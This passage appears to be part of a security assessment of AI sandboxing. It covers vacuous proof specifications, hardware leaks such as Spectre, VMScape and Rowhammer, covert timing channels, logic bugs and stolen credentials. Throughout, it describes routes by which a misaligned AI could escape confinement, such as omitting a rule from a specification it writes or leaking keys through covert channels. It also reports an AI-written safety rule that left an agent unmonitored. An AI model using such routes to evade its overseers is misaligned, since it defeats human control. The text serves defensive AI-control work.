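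Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which an AI writes small programs with proofs. On one standard set of programming problems, the proof checker accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to the specification of what the program should do, and 94.7% had no stated guarantee about their results. For those, the checker confirmed little more than that the program would finish without certain errors.

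The programs may still have been correct despite this result. The earlier system's instructions didn't require such guarantees, and a proof can be useful without referring to a separate specification. But anyone who read only the 99.1% figure would have been badly misled.

A proof can also refer to a specification that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. In their own system, 11% to 15% of accepted programs failed hidden tests, even though every accepted program had to refer to its specification.

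Automatic checks on specifications help, but they don't catch every error. In one trial in *Containment Verification*, the AI writing an agent's safety rules could see the code. The standard template did not fit the agent, and the AI left one field empty. The rule about that field was then true because it had nothing to apply to. The proof succeeded and all three quality checks passed, but the agent's real actions went unmonitored.

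Even a good specification covers only the layer it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the supporting software for a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Every program written in the Lean language needs this software to run, and the proof relied on it being correct. Proofs about machine code, like those for seL4 and Signal, leave less room for such bugs.

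Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof therefore also requires that the AI not control the specification. A misaligned AI could leave out the rule it intends to break, then give a valid proof that the program obeys all the others. Developers can guard against this by finalizing the specification before the AI starts on the code and by confirming that the checker rejects deliberately incorrect programs. DeepMind's system accepts a proof only if it matches a specification that people have already approved. That works when the specification is short enough for someone to read carefully, which is one more reason to keep an AI's sandbox simple.

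## Leaks and faults in the hardware

Flaws in processors and memory chips can let an attacker read another program's secrets, and sometimes take over the whole machine, even when the software contains no errors. Memory-safe languages, CHERI and seL4's proofs offer little protection against such flaws. No publicly known intrusion appears to have relied on one, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a confined AI has fewer easy alternatives than a human criminal. The most reliable remedy is to run the AI's sandbox on a dedicated machine.

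### Why correct software can leak

Programs that a kernel keeps apart still share hardware, including the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor for recently used data. Suppose the restaurant's booking program looks up Alexandria's record, which goes into the cache and pushes out some of another program's data. That other program can't read the record, but it can detect that its own data now takes longer to arrive. Many such delays together may reveal what the booking program has been doing. A leak outside the intended interface, through timing, power use or shared hardware, is called a side channel.

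In 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that made such leaks much more serious. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the result, but traces of the data it fetched can stay in the cache. IT Brew's *Linux systems running on Intel processors may be far more vulnerable* (2024) reports that the flaws could expose protected kernel memory and affected nearly every modern processor. Researchers have been finding new variants ever since.

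Unlike leaks, which reveal data, faults change it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. *PVAC* (2026) explains that if a program makes the chip open one row often enough, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. If the flipped bit is in a table that records which program may use which memory, the program may gain access to the kernel's memory. Chips counter this by refreshing the neighbouring rows before a row has been opened often enough to flip bits. That threshold comes from measurement, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) notes that physical models still don't explain all the main experimental results.

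### What researchers have broken since 2025

The most important boundary for a confined AI is often the one between a virtual machine and its host. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich crossed it with an attack called VMScape, in which an ordinary virtual machine reads the memory of the host program that runs it. The attack reads 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers found and copied a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. They probably spent most of that time finding the key, because copying a 256-bit key at that rate takes one second.

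The paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reproduces, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. Linux kernel documentation adds several other Intel generations. Linux now clears the processor's record of past guesses after a virtual machine runs and before the host program resumes. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown from this at about 1%.

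Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack from ETH Zurich and Google, crossed the boundary between an ordinary program and the kernel. *TFL* (2026) reports that an earlier team flipped bits in only one of ten modules of DDR5, the current standard type of memory. Phoenix worked on all 15 modules tested, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it took full control of a computer in under two minutes. If the 15 were a random sample, at least four-fifths of similar modules are probably vulnerable. But all of them came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the team tested them on only one AMD platform.

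Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by about 8.4%, according to Particle News. The DDR5 standard now includes a better remedy, a counter for each row, but this requires new chips. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists modules made from January 2021 to December 2024 as affected, and many will stay in use for years. In October 2026, Antipov's *Безопасность за чужой счёт* reported that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, although no real attack was known.

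An attack on Cloudflare Workers shows the risk of relying on a memory-safe language to keep programs apart. The service runs customers' code in data centres around the world. To start programs quickly, Cloudflare puts code from thousands of customers in a single process and uses the JavaScript engine to isolate each customer's code. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spectre attack that stole a login token from another program in the same process. The researchers, some of whom work at Cloudflare, used their own programs as both attacker and target, so they read no customer's data.

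The attack read memory at 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times the rate of the best earlier attack on Cloudflare's service. At that rate, reading a 256-byte token takes about three minutes, compared with 17 hours before. About 17 of the token's 2,048 bits would be wrong, but if errors are independent, reading each bit three times and taking the majority would leave fewer than one wrong bit on average. Cloudflare had deployed a detector on the assumption that any attack would be too slow to finish before being detected. It has since improved the detector and used a hardware feature to separate customers' memory. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

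Protected enclaves encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how researchers defeated AMD's version, SEV-SNP, on one EPYC 9135 processor. Using an attack called Mior, they read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They could also forge the signed report that customers use to check which software is running. AMD has listed new firmware for the flaw and planned to send server makers a further update in December 2026.

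Mior doesn't help an AI inside an ordinary virtual machine, because the attacker must already control the hypervisor and the software that starts the server. It would matter more if a company let an AI administer its servers and relied on an enclave to keep certain keys from it, because Mior weakens that protection. Another enclave attack, DDRop, also requires inserting a small circuit board into the server. The board costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), but an AI would need a person to install it.

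Graphics chips are vulnerable to faults too. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers flipped bits on a workstation card despite its error correction and gained full control of the host computer. The chips that run the largest AI models generally use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them. Even so, the attack is a second reason to keep graphics chips out of the sandbox, besides their direct access to memory.

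The measured rates limit how much an AI could steal. At VMScape's 32 bytes per second, copying a model whose weights fill a terabyte would take about 990 years. Copying a password or encryption key takes seconds, and the AI may then be able to use it to copy data much faster. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the Amsterdam research group VUSec, describes an attack that reads the Linux kernel's memory on recent Intel processors at only 8 bytes per second. That was enough to find and copy the scrambled form of the administrator's password. The chip makers told VUSec that software should deal with the flaw, and Linux's developers have added a fix.

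### What the three defences do

Rust offers no protection against these attacks. The processor may predict that Rust's bounds check will pass and read past the end of a buffer before the check finishes. It then discards what it read, so the program still behaves correctly, but the trace in the cache remains. The compiler's checks also depend on only the program being able to change its data, and Rowhammer can change that data too.

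CHERI by itself does little against these leaks and faults. Its rules limit what a program may read or write, but not how long that takes. A designer could make the processor check a capability's bounds before executing speculatively, which would stop some Spectre attacks, but programs would still share the cache. A Rowhammer bit flip might even widen a stored capability's bounds without clearing its validity tag, because the flip changes memory without a program writing to it. Memory tagging is more directly vulnerable. Schwarzl and colleagues cite an attack that used Spectre to read Arm's memory tags.

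seL4's proofs assume that neither problem occurs. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says the verification "has no concept of time". An AI that can't find a flaw in the kernel therefore has good reason to look for leaks through the caches.

### When a program wants to be overheard

Most research on side channels assumes a spy is trying to learn secrets from an honest program. That program can be written to protect itself. Good encryption software, for example, has a running time that doesn't depend on the key, which leaves a spy with little to measure. A misaligned AI may instead be the program that leaks, and it will make its signal as clear as it can.

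The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this difficulty in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might create a temporary file whose existence is a signal, or encode a message in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy computation and idling in a pattern that another program on the same machine detects as changes in speed. Lampson called channels that nobody intended for communication covert channels. He observed that any effect the program has on the system, however small, can carry a message.

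Noise can slow a leak without stopping it. If a channel garbles a fraction *p* of its signals, each signal can carry 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. When 45% of signals arrive wrong, close to the 50% expected from pure chance, each signal carries about 0.007 bits, so the sender needs roughly 140 signals per bit. At 1,000 signals per second, a 256-bit key still leaks in about 35 seconds.

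A confined AI would also need another program on the same hardware that can receive its message and pass it on. Cloud servers make this more plausible, because one machine may run copies of the same model for different customers, and some of those copies may have internet access.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into each channel. Suppose an operator lets an AI answer at any of 1,024 moments, one millisecond apart. The choice of moment carries 10 bits, so the timing of 1,000 answers could reveal 39 keys of 256 bits each. Releasing every answer at the end of that period removes the information from the timing and delays each answer by at most about a second. The wording of the answers can still hide a message. Accepting only "yes" or "no" limits this to one bit per answer but makes the AI much less useful.

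Closing the channels inside a shared machine is harder. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson suggested the less demanding compromise of limiting how much information a channel can carry and accepting the remaining leakage.

### Time protection

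*Time Protection* (2018), by researchers working on seL4, argues that an operating system should prevent programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it prevents them from reading each other's memory. In their design, the kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches. Before switching to another program, it clears the smaller caches and the processor's record of past guesses, then waits so that every switch takes the same time. The next program therefore starts with the processor in the same state, whatever the last one did.

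The slowdown depends largely on how often the kernel switches. Suppose clearing and waiting take 50 microseconds (an invented figure). Switching every 10 milliseconds would take 0.5% of the processor's time, and switching every millisecond would take 5%. Programs also run more slowly with a smaller share of the cache. The VMScape fix, which clears one part of the processor, causes a 1% slowdown, but full time protection has to clear more. An operator who runs a few long jobs in separate partitions could probably accept the slowdown more easily than a cloud company that switches between thousands of small ones.

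*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) expresses time protection in a form that researchers can connect to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. A complete proof would also need a guarantee about the hardware, because the kernel can only clear or divide the parts of the processor that its developers know about and the manufacturer lets it control.

Manufacturers can be wrong about which of their chips leak. In July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of timing leaks in earlier server processors and said that its newer Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable to them. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD has since corrected this statement, saying that Zen 5 is affected and also has a new leak of the same kind. By the time Google announced the problem, it had protected the boundaries between its customers' virtual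 machines, but customers still needed to update the software inside their own. A proof that relied on AMD's first statement would have been mathematically valid but would not have applied to the real Zen 5 chips.

### Why criminals have not used these flaws

Working attacks exist, but no intrusions are known. As of 12 November 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none of the three Zen 5 flaws, and neither AMD nor Google had reported any attacks. The GCVE entry for Phoenix records only a proof of concept. Lampson warned, however, that a customer whose data has leaked will generally see no sign of it, so a few intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

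Hardware attacks are difficult, which partly explains why few are known to have been used outside research. The attacker has to run code on the right machine, often on the same processor core as the victim, and an attack tuned for one chip may fail on the next. But academic teams have repeatedly overcome these problems, and governments could hire people with the same skills. The larger reason is probably that attackers have easier options. Someone who can buy a stolen password or exploit a missing permission check gains little from spending months on a leak of a few bytes per second.

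A confined AI already runs code on the target machine, which an outside attacker must first find a way to do. It can also spend days collecting data from a slow leak. It has no accounts to misuse, so if the operator has also put a verified kernel underneath it, the hardware may be the best technical route left. The AI would still have to identify the chip and adapt an attack to it, perhaps without an accurate clock. Removing the clock helps only if the AI can't reach another one. Schwarzl and colleagues obtained usable timing from a computer more than 1,200 km away.

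Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that start from ordinary code running on the target machine: VMScape, Phoenix, GPUThor, the attack on Cloudflare, VUSec's attack and the Zen 5 leaks. No single computer is vulnerable to all six, and some fixes came out before the attack details did. Even so, an operator who runs an AI on shared servers should assume that at least one usable hardware flaw is unknown or unpatched at any given time.

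### Separate machines

An operator can avoid most of this by putting the sandbox on a computer that holds nothing else of value, and keeping the monitoring software, passwords and other customers' work on other machines. Spectre then can't reveal a key that was never in the machine, and Rowhammer can damage only what the AI already controls. Lampson considered total isolation impractical on a shared system, because even an ordinary request to the operating system could carry a signal. With separate hardware, the operator has to guard only the connection between the machines.

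The main cost of giving each sandbox its own server is wasted capacity. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour and could hold 50 sandboxes. Each sandbox then costs 4 cents an hour if they share the server, and $2 if it has the server to itself. That is affordable for a laboratory testing a dangerous new model. Cloudflare fits thousands of customers into one process, and its business would not be viable if each needed a separate machine. As a compromise, an operator could group only sandboxes that hold equally sensitive data and accept that they may leak to one another. This fails if the operator relies on the AIs in those sandboxes not to cooperate, for example when one copy of a model checks another's work.

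The connection between machines can also let the AI reach the other machine, through a network card with direct access to memory or a faulty program on the receiving end. The simplest safe design is a link that carries only short messages in a fixed format at fixed times, with a small program on the receiving machine to check them. That program is a good candidate for Rust or a proof of correctness, because the AI can reach it only by sending messages.

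## Logic errors and unsafe settings

A program can handle memory correctly and still do the wrong thing, and memory-safe languages and CHERI do little to prevent this. Only six of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranked most dangerous in 2025 are memory errors. Better programming interfaces could prevent many of the others. Mistakes in access permissions are harder to prevent because someone has to write the right rule for each program. AI has also become good at finding logic errors, including ones that older tools missed.

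### How memory-safe code goes wrong

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates bugs that break universal rules from bugs that break rules specific to one program. "Never read freed memory" is a universal rule, so a language's designers can build it into the compiler once for every program in that language. "Every voter can only vote once" applies to very few programs, and only the people who commission a voting program can say they want it.

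The restaurant's booking program could be in Rust from the first line to the last and still have any of the following faults.

The program that lets any visitor cancel any booking lacks an authorisation check. It may confirm that Alexandria has logged in, but not that the booking is hers.

The program may also allow injection. Suppose it looks up a guest by building a database command around the name the guest types. If the guest types part of a command instead of a name, the database runs it. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, because the input stays inside its buffer.

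Other programs don't sufficiently check the data they receive in files or messages. If the restaurant accepts bookings as files from partner websites and lets each file specify what kind of object the program builds, an attacker's file may make the program build an object that runs commands. In a milder case, the verified compression library written in Lean had no proof for the code that opens archives. The blog kirancodes.me reports that a 156-byte file could crash that code by listing the size of its contents as several exabytes.

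After login, many websites give the visitor a token, which is a signed record of who the visitor is. If the program doesn't check the signature properly, anyone can forge a token that identifies them as a manager. The Go library in Trail of Bits' list had this kind of fault and accepted forged signatures.

Even when the code has no faults, whoever installs the restaurant's database may leave the factory password in place, or let the whole internet connect when only the booking program needs to. Statistics based on CVEs understate such mistakes, because a CVE normally describes a flaw in a product, not one customer's settings. Test environments for AI have also had unintended openings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, for example, describes Claude models that got into three organisations' real systems.

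### Log4Shell

The best-known logic error in memory-safe code is Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep a record of what happens. Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer, and it could then run the code that came back. Programs routinely log text from strangers, such as user names and chat messages, so a stranger could take over a server by sending it a line of text. The flaw had been in the library since 2013.

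The developers built the feature on purpose and it worked as intended, but they overlooked that text from strangers would reach it. The flaw involved no buffer overflow or dangling pointer, so a faithful translation into Rust would have kept it, and a CHERI processor would have had nothing to trap. A verified kernel would have confined the attacker to the partition that ran the Java program, but the attacker could still have reached any data and passwords there.

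### Memory errors in the CWE Top 25

MITRE gives each type of weakness a CWE number and each year ranks the 25 most dangerous by how common and severe they are. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) also shows how many vulnerabilities of each type are in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The table groups the 25 types and adds the CHERIoT team's assessment of its own design.

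| Group | Types on the list | Exploited vulnerabilities | CHERIoT's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors: out-of-bounds write and read, use of freed memory, three kinds of buffer overflow | 6 | 39 | Recompiling stops all 6 |
| Injection: into web pages, database commands, system commands, program code and other commands | 5 | 40 | Sets all 5 aside as rare on embedded devices |
| Access control: missing or incorrect authorisation, missing login, other access failures, changing a record's number to reach someone else's | 5 | 16 | Design patterns deal with 1; 4 remain |
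| Untrusted data: file names that lead outside a folder, dangerous uploads, unsafe rebuilding of objects, poor input checks | 4 | 27 | Design patterns deal with 2; 1 set aside; 1 remains |
| Other: null pointers, no limits on resources, exposed information, two kinds of forged web request | 5 | 1 | Design patterns deal with 2; 2 set aside; 1 remains |
| **Total** | **25** | **123** | |

Memory errors make up 24% of the types and 32% of the exploited vulnerabilities. The 32% is close to the 35% in Google's count of zero-days for 2025, though the two counts probably share some cases. Null-pointer errors are in the last group because they usually only crash the program. Counting them as memory errors would raise the number of memory-error types from six to seven and leave the number of exploited memory-error vulnerabilities at 39.

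The list is a poor guide to trends. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the organisation stopped folding detailed labels into broader ones that year. This change added three kinds of buffer overflow to the list, half of its six memory errors. It probably also explains part of the drop in out-of-bounds writes from second place to fifth. Missing authorisation rose from ninth to fourth, but this may partly reflect better labelling, because more CVE publishers began to supply their own labels that year.

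The assessment that CHERIoT's design patterns deal with these five types needs a closer look, because the people who made it also build the system. Their strongest example is missing authorisation. If a programmer forgets to check whether someone may open a network connection, the connection fails because there is no capability to present, whereas on an ordinary system it would succeed. The same mechanism limits how much memory a compartment can reserve.

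The other three are weaker. CHERIoT counts file names that lead outside a folder as prevented, but the system has no file system yet, so this is a plan based on other capability systems. Compartments limit the damage from unsafe rebuilding of objects but don't prevent the error. A null pointer still causes a trap, but the program can recover from it.

The restaurant's cancellation fault fits number 24 on the list, in which a user reaches someone else's record by changing the record number. The team puts this type among the six that CHERIoT doesn't prevent. The operating system controls network connections, so it can require a capability for each one. But bookings exist only inside the restaurant's program, so cancelling one requires a capability only if the programmers design the program that way.

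On a company's servers, the eight types that the team set aside account for the largest share of exploited vulnerabilities, 44 of 123. The types that recompiling stops account for 39. Even if all five design patterns worked perfectly, CHERIoT's methods would cover 60 of the 123, or about half.

### What AI finds

Logic errors don't trigger an automatic report, as memory errors do under AddressSanitizer, because a program that breaks an unwritten rule may keep running normally. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Fleischer, Matrosov, Carlini and Nasr compared four ways of using a language model to find such errors.

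The researchers gave each method three attempts at each of 21 logic errors that developers had already fixed in three data-compression and image libraries and the database engine SQLite. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for the model Mythos 5 when the researchers told it which rule each error broke.

| Method | How it works | Errors found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
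| Informal proof | The model tries to prove the code correct and looks at where the argument fails | 21 |
| Code review | The model reads the code and looks for faults | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | A tool works out which inputs would lead the program down each path | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A tool runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, with checks that the model wrote | 1 |

Without being told the rule, the model found 11 of the 21 errors by code review and eight by informal proof. That difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. But informal proof had found all 21 when the model was told the rule, and the large drop to eight favours defenders who write their rules down, because an attacker usually has to guess what a program is supposed to do.

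Without hints, Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 errors, while the newer Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2's success rate was 71%, but with so few cases its true rate for similar errors could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%. Antipov adds that newer models have memorized some of the old errors from their training, which would inflate their scores.

Besides the 21, the models found 316 other errors in the old versions of these projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. Memorisation can't explain those 127, because nobody had reported them before. The team also applied the same methods to current software, and four of the results are directly relevant to the defences in this assessment.

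**The Linux checker.** Linux lets other software supply small programs, called eBPF programs, that run inside the kernel for jobs such as counting network packets. A checker examines each one first and should reject any that could misuse memory. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 faults in the checker's reasoning. One, present since 2020, let a user of the machine gain rights they should not have. Kernel developers have been releasing fixes for months, and Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) records a large batch in early September, some of which may come from Anthropic's reports. In these cases a logic error in the checker lets a memory error into the kernel. Rewriting the checker in Rust would not have helped, because Rust doesn't check whether the checker's rules are right. An operator can avoid the problem by refusing eBPF programs from a sandbox.

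**The Rust compiler.** Claude also tried to prove that ordinary Rust code always respects the types of its data, and found several dozen cases in which it doesn't. One is the compiler flaw that Anthropic published in December. It dates from April 2019, and five lines of code can trigger it. Faisal reports that Rust's maintainers have about 178 similar issues open. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs, not vulnerabilities in the usual sense, but they are logic errors in the compiler, which enforces Rust's memory safety.

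A program that assists the Mac's file manager runs with full control of the machine. Any user could get it to change who owned system files, and so gain full control too. Apple's memory tagging doesn't prevent this attack because no memory error occurs. Apple has fixed the flaw.

Caliptra is an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks whether the chip's firmware is genuine. Its own software is mostly written in Rust. A flaw let an attacker swap the firmware after the check but before the chip loaded it. The developers have fixed the flaw.

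People still had to confirm what the models found. Carlini, who isn't a Rust expert, asked developers who know the language to verify the compiler flaw before filing it, and he is holding back other possible flaws until someone can check them.

### Whether attackers switch to logic errors

If defenders removed most memory errors, attackers might use logic errors instead, and memory safety would then change how attackers get in more than how often they succeed.

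Memory errors are not yet scarce enough to test this directly. The remote attack on Linux that Anthropic reported in October used memory that had already been freed. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), the attack gave full control of servers that use a particular network feature, and two of the most widely used Linux versions still lacked a fix. In 2025, real attackers still relied heavily on memory errors to attack browsers and kernels.

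Some evidence suggests a switch from memory errors to logic bugs. In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, a talk about flaws in the barriers that browsers put between websites, Drescher (2026) says attention is moving to logic bugs because of languages such as Rust. At Android, other vulnerabilities increased as memory errors declined. But both examples describe what researchers look for or find, and researchers may switch before attackers do.

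Web software is better evidence. It has few memory errors of its own, yet content management systems alone accounted for a third of VulnCheck's new entries in early 2026. This shows that a lack of memory errors does little to deter attackers when other flaws are plentiful, though it doesn't show that the same attackers would switch methods.

Logic errors can be more convenient for an attacker than memory errors. An exploit for a memory error may fail when memory isn't laid out as the attacker expected, but a missing check is absent on every attempt. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* describes one flaw from July 2026, which an attacker can exploit from a normal user's account, as "pure-logic, 100% reliable".

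Human specialists who have spent ten years on memory exploits may be slow to switch to logic errors, but an AI has no such habits to overcome and can search for both kinds of flaw at once. How much memory safety constrains a misaligned AI therefore depends largely on how many logic errors remain in the software it can reach.

As a rough model, suppose that a piece of software contains *n* usable flaws on average and that flaws occur independently. The chance that it contains at least one is then 1 − e^(−n). Suppose a large system has an average of seven usable memory errors and three usable logic errors (invented figures), and a small one has a hundredth as many of each. A memory-safe language removes 99% of the memory errors in both.

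| | Average flaws before | Chance of at least one | Average flaws after | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large system | 10 | more than 99.9% | 3.07 | 95% |
| Small system | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.031 | 3.0% |

The memory-safe language removes the same proportion of flaws from each system. This barely hinders an attacker who can find the remaining logic errors in the large system, but it cuts the chance that any attack route exists in the small one by more than two-thirds. An attacker's switch to logic errors therefore cancels most of the benefit of memory safety in a large system, but only part of it in a small sandbox.

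### What prevents logic errors

Some logic errors break rules that are general enough to build into a programming interface. To prevent database injection, the program sends the command and the guest's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Similar interfaces can stop file names from leading outside a folder, or accept plain data from a file without letting the data determine which objects the program builds. Injection, file names that lead outside a folder, and unsafe rebuilding of objects account for 61 of the 123 exploited vulnerabilities in MITRE's figures.

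That half is an upper limit, because the interfaces only help if programmers use them. Database injection is still second on MITRE's list, although its remedy is decades old. Like memory-safe languages, safer interfaces remove a type of flaw wherever people adopt them, but using them doesn't prove anything about a particular program. They belong in secure infrastructure, but an interface isn't verified unless someone has proved that it is correct and that no code bypasses it.

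Each program needs its own access control rule. For the restaurant, the rule might be that only the guest who made a booking, or a manager, may cancel it. Once someone writes the rule down, a proof can show that no sequence of requests can violate it. This is verified infrastructure in the full sense, but the proof covers only the rules people thought to include.

Companies have begun to do this for ordinary software. Category, which develops blockchain software, proved that its system never starts processing a payment whose sender can't cover the fee. Breaking this rule would halt the whole network, and a similar failure stopped another company's network in May 2026. Category first proved the rule for a simplified model of its checks. That proof didn't cover the code the company runs until Category also proved that the real C++ function matches the model. The work also exposed errors in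 the original design.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. This limits what an attacker gains from an error, though it doesn't remove the error. The usual Log4Shell attack required the server to contact the attacker's computer, which many servers have no reason to be able to do. The Mac flaw was serious largely because the helper program had full control of the machine. Least privilege is only partly verified, because a kernel like seL4 can provably enforce permissions but a person chooses them. Settings also change after installation. A proof about database software remains valid even if an administrator later opens the database to the internet, so operators need to keep testing from outside what a stranger can reach.

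AI code review is the easiest of these measures to start using. Older scanners look for known patterns. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's review tool instead traces how data moves through a program, which lets it catch access-control flaws that no set of patterns covers. WorkOS says its own AI review found serious logic errors that its existing tools and human reviewers had missed, and that each might have taken an experienced researcher days to find. The company fixed them and saw no sign that anyone had exploited them.

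A model's review of code gives less assurance than formal verification, even when it uses Anthropic's informal proofs, because no proof checker tests those proofs and the model can miss errors. Still, if defenders run the strongest available model over a sandbox's code before using the sandbox, and can fix the errors it reports, a similarly capable attacker should have fewer left to find.

Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI finds in its code. Handing the repairs to AI has not solved this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models seldom blocked every known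 way of exploiting a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the faulty code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, but an operator who relies on AI repairs for a sandbox should have each one checked by an engineer who knows the code.

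## Credentials, permissions and deceived people

An attacker with a valid login doesn't need a flaw in the software, so memory-safe code, CHERI and verified kernels do little to stop them. In the latest breach statistics, roughly as many intrusions begin with stolen credentials or deceived people as with exploited vulnerabilities. Hardware keys and narrow permissions close some of these routes, but an AI agent usually holds permissions that its operator gave it on purpose.

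### Why a login is enough

Suppose an attacker learns the restaurant manager's password. The booking program accepts it and shows the attacker every guest's details. Rust wouldn't prevent this, because no memory error occurs, and neither would a CHERI processor, because every pointer stays within its bounds. seL4 would enforce the manager's permissions exactly, but those permissions include reading the guest list.

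A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a login token, or a key that one program uses to log in to another. Anyone who copies a token can usually use it until it expires, without knowing the password.

An AI agent often already has access that an attacker would have to steal. A coding assistant that runs under a developer's account can normally read whatever the developer can, including tokens in configuration files. Criminals already exploit this access. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes malware called QUIETVAULT that looks for AI command-line tools on an infected machine and gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. Mandiant has seen malware use these tools to steal tokens for GitHub and NPM, where developers store and publish code. In those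 cases the AI was following a criminal's instructions, but a misaligned agent could run the same search with the same access.

The closest human parallel to a misaligned AI agent is probably the North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They have valid accounts and do the work, but they serve someone else's aims. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, these workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. A company can record an AI agent's actions more completely than an employee's, but someone still has to notice that a series of permitted actions adds up to something harmful.

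### How intrusions begin

Two yearly reports are the main sources on how attackers first get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers its own investigations in 2025. Phishing means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a link or giving away a password. In pretexting, the attacker first builds trust with an invented story, often by phone.

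| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Access gained earlier by another group | not given separately | 10% |
| Insiders | left out | 6% |
| Everything else | not given | 26% |

Credentials and deception add up to 35% in Verizon's figures and 26% in Mandiant's, or 32% if Mandiant's insiders are included.

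The reports agree closely on exploits but less closely on the rest, partly because they sort cases differently. Mandiant separates email phishing from voice phishing, while Verizon separates a simple lure from an invented story, so a phone call could fall under either Verizon category. Mandiant also has a category for access that another group gained earlier, which hides how that group got in. If a criminal buys a password that someone else obtained by phishing, investigators may see only a normal login and record the cause as stolen credentials.

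The samples differ too. Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, and its breakdown is based on 19,905 breaches. Mandiant counts only cases it investigated, and its results depend heavily on which clients hire it. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, exploits fell from 64% of its cases in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

To break into a cloud service, an attacker mainly needs someone's account. SecurityWeek reports that exploits started only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, while 68% started with voice phishing (23%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) or insiders (14%). An AI agent in a modern office works largely with cloud services.

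The share of breaches that begin with an exploit is probably rising. Verizon's figure was 20% a year earlier, and exploits are now the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19-year history. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% over the same period. Security Point Break (2026) notes that it fell partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. If all the pretexting cases would previously have counted as credential abuse, the real fall was only from 22% to 19%.

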